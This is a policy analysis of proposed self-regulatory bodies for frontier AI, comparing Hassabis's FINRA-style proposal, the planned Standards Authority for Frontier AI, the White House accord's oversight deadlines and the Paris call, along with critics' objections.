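If the review is voluntary, a lab that volunteers for the full 30 days can lose its lead to a rival that does not, just as a lab that pauses alone can. This risk is greatest when a rival is close behind, although the lab could reduce it by submitting the model while it finishes its own work. Hassabis suggested that labs would value the prestige of having a model important enough to test, but prestige seems a weak reason to give up a lead.

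Much depends on how soon the review becomes mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory. Hassabis's condition was that the tests be "effective and robust", but he set no date and did not say who would decide whether the tests had met it. Labs that helped write the tests could have an interest in judging them unready, since that would delay mandatory review.

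The proposal won support quickly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

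### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which David Siegel had suggested to Joichi Ito as an example. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

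FINRA has powers that no AI industry body has. Federal law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so a firm cannot escape the rules by resigning. FINRA examines members' records and practices, and can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

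Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. For those firms, the expected penalty, qP in the worked example, was smaller than the cost of compliance.

Kahn also cited FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", to warn investors. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had this power, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it.

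An AI body could impose a heavier penalty than FINRA, because keeping a leading model off the American market would cost its developer far more than most fines. But it would depend on far fewer companies for its funding. FINRA has thousands of members, while six labs sharing the costs equally would each supply about 17 per cent of an AI body's income. The staff might hesitate to block a product from a company that paid that much.

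### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that this work was on a body based on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

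The plan for a body without government oversight was a fallback. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relayed much of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

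Zuckerberg's opposition may also help explain why the companies did not give the work to the Forum, since Meta has a seat on its board. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have seats, were not among the reported planners, even though Nadella had endorsed Hassabis's proposal. A new body let the three labs start without getting the others to agree.

According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, which critics had noticed was missing from the White House commitments of 2023. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but part of the group doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complicated tests.

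The authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. This would be a serious omission, because testing before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open model.

The working group had discussed several possible leaders but had not yet approached all of them. They included Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State; Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. The candidates for science adviser were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. Both have relevant expertise but also possible conflicts of interest, because METR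 might need the authority's accreditation and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The authority had not visibly launched by early December. The Information reported only a plan, though at least one news aggregator has described the authority as already operating. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also described it as a plan, and added that The Next Web had not independently verified The Information's report and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

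| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, under federal law | No, but its tests would later become compulsory for frontier models | No legal duty to join, and membership rules undecided |
| Examinations | Its staff examine firms | It tests models, with help from government and outside auditors | Third parties test models, and its own role is undecided |
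| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | None announced |
| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |

The plan outlines examinations but lacks the other features. Accrediting auditors would still improve on the Forum, since an inspector whom rivals accept could give each lab better evidence of how careful the others are. In the worked example's notation, the probability of detection q could rise above zero while the penalty P stayed close to zero, apart from any damage to a company's reputation.

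Government supervision would also have given the companies some protection from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to fixed brokerage commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Without a similar supervisor, members of the Standards Authority would have little basis for that defence if customers sued over a standard that delayed a product.

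### The White House accord and its deadlines

In President Trump's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a partly different group of companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) promised to strengthen their internal oversight of AI models.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the White House listed these promises:

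| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

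As worded, some of these promises are smaller than they first appear. By December, companies need only publish a "roadmap and timeline" for the controls, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quoted the White House statement more fully. The January standards are "internal", which could mean that each company writes its own, and the committee meeting is only an aim.

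The dates are also in an awkward order. Each company will hire an auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The Standards Authority, if it launches, may not be ready to accredit auditors until later still. Each company will therefore choose and pay its own auditor, with no common test of the auditor's competence or independence. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because they took fees from the companies whose debt they graded.

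Still, the accord has some strengths that the Standards Authority lacks. It includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had resisted a new regulator, and its deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to check whether a company has met them. On 1 January, for example, anyone should be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

### The Joint Commitment and the Paris call

In October the White House and some leading AI companies released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described it as a voluntary path towards a self-regulation standard. He thought it was a positive step but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

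It is unclear whether the commitment and the accord are parts of one agreement or two separate texts. Both are voluntary and involve the White House and leading AI companies. When the White House set the December and January deadlines, the passages that Reuters quoted referred to compliance with the accord and did not mention the commitment. The published summary of Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November, also lists the accord among voluntary federal measures but not the commitment. The new deadlines therefore seem to belong to the accord.

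Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, announced in November, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose what their models can do, follow common technical standards and report on how their systems behave.

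The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Canada announced its support, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The promise to shut systems down stands out because it requires action, but it applies only after something has gone wrong and does not slow development beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies known to have joined the accord, the Paris call and the planning for the Standards Authority. A company in all three could have overlapping duties to test and report, though a common set of tests could satisfy several at once.

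### Objections and replies

On 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but thought the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere's signature on the Paris call is consistent with this, since six governments also signed it and it was open to others. According to 李, some people in the industry also worried that the Standards Authority would become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say over the rules.

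Hassabis had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance by calling for open-source representatives on the board and an exemption for models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, the exemption avoided the charge of regulatory capture. However, it protects small developers only until they catch up, when they would have to meet standards that their established rivals had helped to write. The reports also name no open-model developer that joined the three labs in planning the authority.

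The exemption also creates a safety problem. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have today's dangerous hacking abilities, and much worse biological and nuclear ones. His proposed body would regularly update its definition of a frontier model as AI improved. If the threshold rose with the best models, an open model 18 months behind them could fall below it and go untested despite having the abilities he feared. The body could avoid this by also testing any model that reached a fixed level of dangerous ability.

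Advocacy groups objected to letting companies set the standards at all. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, published *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*. The blueprint proposed that a federal regulator set standards that could never fall below a level already reached, and that the government have emergency powers subject to quick court review. Several company frameworks allow a lab to relax its safeguards if a careless rival has gone ahead, and rules of this kind would prevent that.

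The usual reply is that Washington was not offering such a regulator. In July, Kahn doubted that FINRA was the best model but thought a body like it might be the closest thing available under the Trump administration. The plan still included SEC supervision then, so the argument is a weaker defence of a body with no government supervisor. Congress also had bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports and tests before deployment. None had become law by late November, and a voluntary authority might give legislators an excuse to leave them unfinished.

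Some critics accepted the general model but wanted to change how it would work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, argued that AI companies should not fund decisions about what counts as safe. Companies could instead fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This would be a useful safeguard because a standard affects every later test. However, government or philanthropy would then have to pay for the standards.

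The three also pointed out that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that benchmarks quickly become too easy. They doubted that the public would trust an organisation that measured the dangers that companies and security agencies feared while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. The Partnership covers those subjects, but it has no part in the reported plan.

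ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* observed that foreign developers have little reason to obey an American body. The exception is access to the US market, which could be a strong incentive if the tests became law. But the Standards Authority cannot grant or deny that access, so a Chinese lab could ignore the authority and still release its model weights worldwide. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

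The most sceptical comment reported by 李 came from a person who had worked on matters connected with the Forum. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry without necessarily solving the problem. The source was anonymous, but the history gives the comment some weight, since the White House asked companies to establish or join a forum in 2023 and three of them were planning another body three years later. The companies' best reply would be that the new body will have outsiders test models and check promises, which the earlier ones did not.

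An Illinois law will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, so competent auditors would be needed whether or not the authority launches. Lawmakers could then decide whether an industry body should choose who is qualified to audit its own members.
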